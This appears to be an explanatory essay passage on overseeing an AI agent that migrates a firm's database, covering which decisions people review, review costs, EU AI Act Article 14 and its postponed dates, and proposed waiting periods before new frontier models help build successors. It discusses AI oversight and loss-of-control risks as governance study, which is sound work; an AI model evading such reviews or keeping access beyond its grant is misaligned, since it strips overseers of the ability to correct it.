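| Decision | Horizon | Can the firm undo it? | Who decides | When people review it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move to a new system | Eight years or more | Only at great expense | Managers | Before the job starts |
| Keep customer data on the firm's servers | Permanent if data gets out | Not once data has left | Managers | When anyone asks for an exception |
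| Data layout | Eight years | In minutes on Friday, at great expense by spring | Billing and a database engineer, from the agent's options | Before copying starts, and after three months |
| Order of copying tables | Minutes | Yes | Agent | Only if automatic tests fail |
| Merging duplicate customers | Months, until someone complains | Yes, if the agent keeps the originals | Agent, under a written rule | A sample on Saturday |
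| The agent's access | A weekend, or years if nobody withdraws it | Yes, but not what the agent did with it | Head of operations | Access ends at noon on Monday |
| Switch the business to the new database | Days | Easily, until new orders arrive | Head of operations | Sunday evening, after the tests |
| Delete the old database | Permanent | No | Head of operations, with a new permission | A month later, just before deletion |

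The decision on the layout belongs to the people most likely to know what is wrong with it, not to the head of operations or the agent.

A person should check some of the agent's merges of duplicate customer records, even though each merge is small, tactical and reversible. If the agent treats two branches of one client as the same customer, it will make the same mistake hundreds of times. Someone who checks 50 random merges has a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects one merge in ten, but only about a 40% chance of seeing one that affects one in a hundred.

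### What the reviews cost

Suppose two people spend an hour each on the layout, and someone spends half an hour on the sample, half an hour on the switch, a quarter of an hour on the deletion and an hour looking at the layout again three months later. The total of four and a quarter hours is small compared with the three weeks an engineer would need to do the job, but overseeing ten such jobs a week would take more than 40 hours.

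Management researchers call the number of people one manager can supervise the "span of control". Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. There probably isn't a single number, because the answer varies with the work. The estimate of a quarter of an hour per check for the migration may also be low, since most of the 12 researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed before building Atlas needed an hour or more to make sense of one run. If a check takes an hour and a half, the formula for checking intervals gives a check every 11 hours instead of every 4.4.

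Reviews also keep the agent waiting. If it proposes a layout at eight on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine the next morning, it loses 13 hours. The work takes about thirty hours and the weekend has about sixty, so there is time for one such wait but not for three. The firm could easily improve this by asking for the plan on Friday afternoon, while the people from billing are still at their desks.

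A careful firm's losses to competitors that skip the reviews are harder to estimate. Delaying one migration makes little difference, but the delays could add up for a company that hands agents decisions like this every day. Tomašev and colleagues note that in high-stakes work, monitoring can make using an agent more expensive than hiring a person. A law that binds all the competitors reduces the disadvantage of being careful.

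### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, online edition of the text as amended in July 2026). The oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

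As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

If a system uses biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

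Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Baum and colleagues argue that a written agenda with regular reviews can satisfy it, provided that people can also step in and stop the agent.

None of this applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

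Most high-risk systems already in use on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Agents get new models every few months, so exempt agents could soon lose that status if a new model counts as a significant change.

The migration agent would probably not count as high-risk, since moving customer records isn't on the list of sensitive uses. Even if it did, Article 14 would help more with the deletion than with the layout. A stop button can prevent a deletion, but nobody would have reason to press it while the agent was creating a table with one address column. Being aware of over-reliance may not help much either, because a reviewer who knows that attention drifts can still approve the fiftieth request without reading it.

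### A wait before the next model

AI companies face a decision similar to the layout one when they choose whether to let a new model help build the next. The decision takes a moment, but a flaw in the new model could affect its successors in ways that are hard to trace.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that people are less likely to lose control of a model if its developers will delay it at signs of trouble, whether by choice or by law. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. This would leave time to review a strategic decision before other work builds on it.

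The wait is useful only if somebody examines the model in the meantime. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the accompanying principles, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access.

One objection is that the wait wouldn't slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 60-day wait to a recent forecasting model of AI progress. In this forecast, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrived only about four months later, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI system, which was only slightly behind. That delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

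This is a serious problem if the purpose is to postpone superintelligence, but for review, losing four months is a fairly small drawback given the chance to examine each new model for two months. The result also comes from a single forecasting model, which isn't enough to settle the question.

Competition is a more practical difficulty. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, perhaps because Anthropic thinks a longer one would put it too far behind rivals that don't wait. At the pace METR measured, time horizons grow by almost half in 60 days.

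Critics also question the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in that essay that calling for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A leading company might well benefit from a rule that slows everyone down. That is a good reason to let someone outside the company decide when the wait ends, though it doesn't make the wait a bad idea.

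A sixty-day review would also find only the faults that tests can reveal in that time. If a flaw appears only in the systems a model helps build, reviewers would have to look for it in the next model before that model starts work on its own successor.
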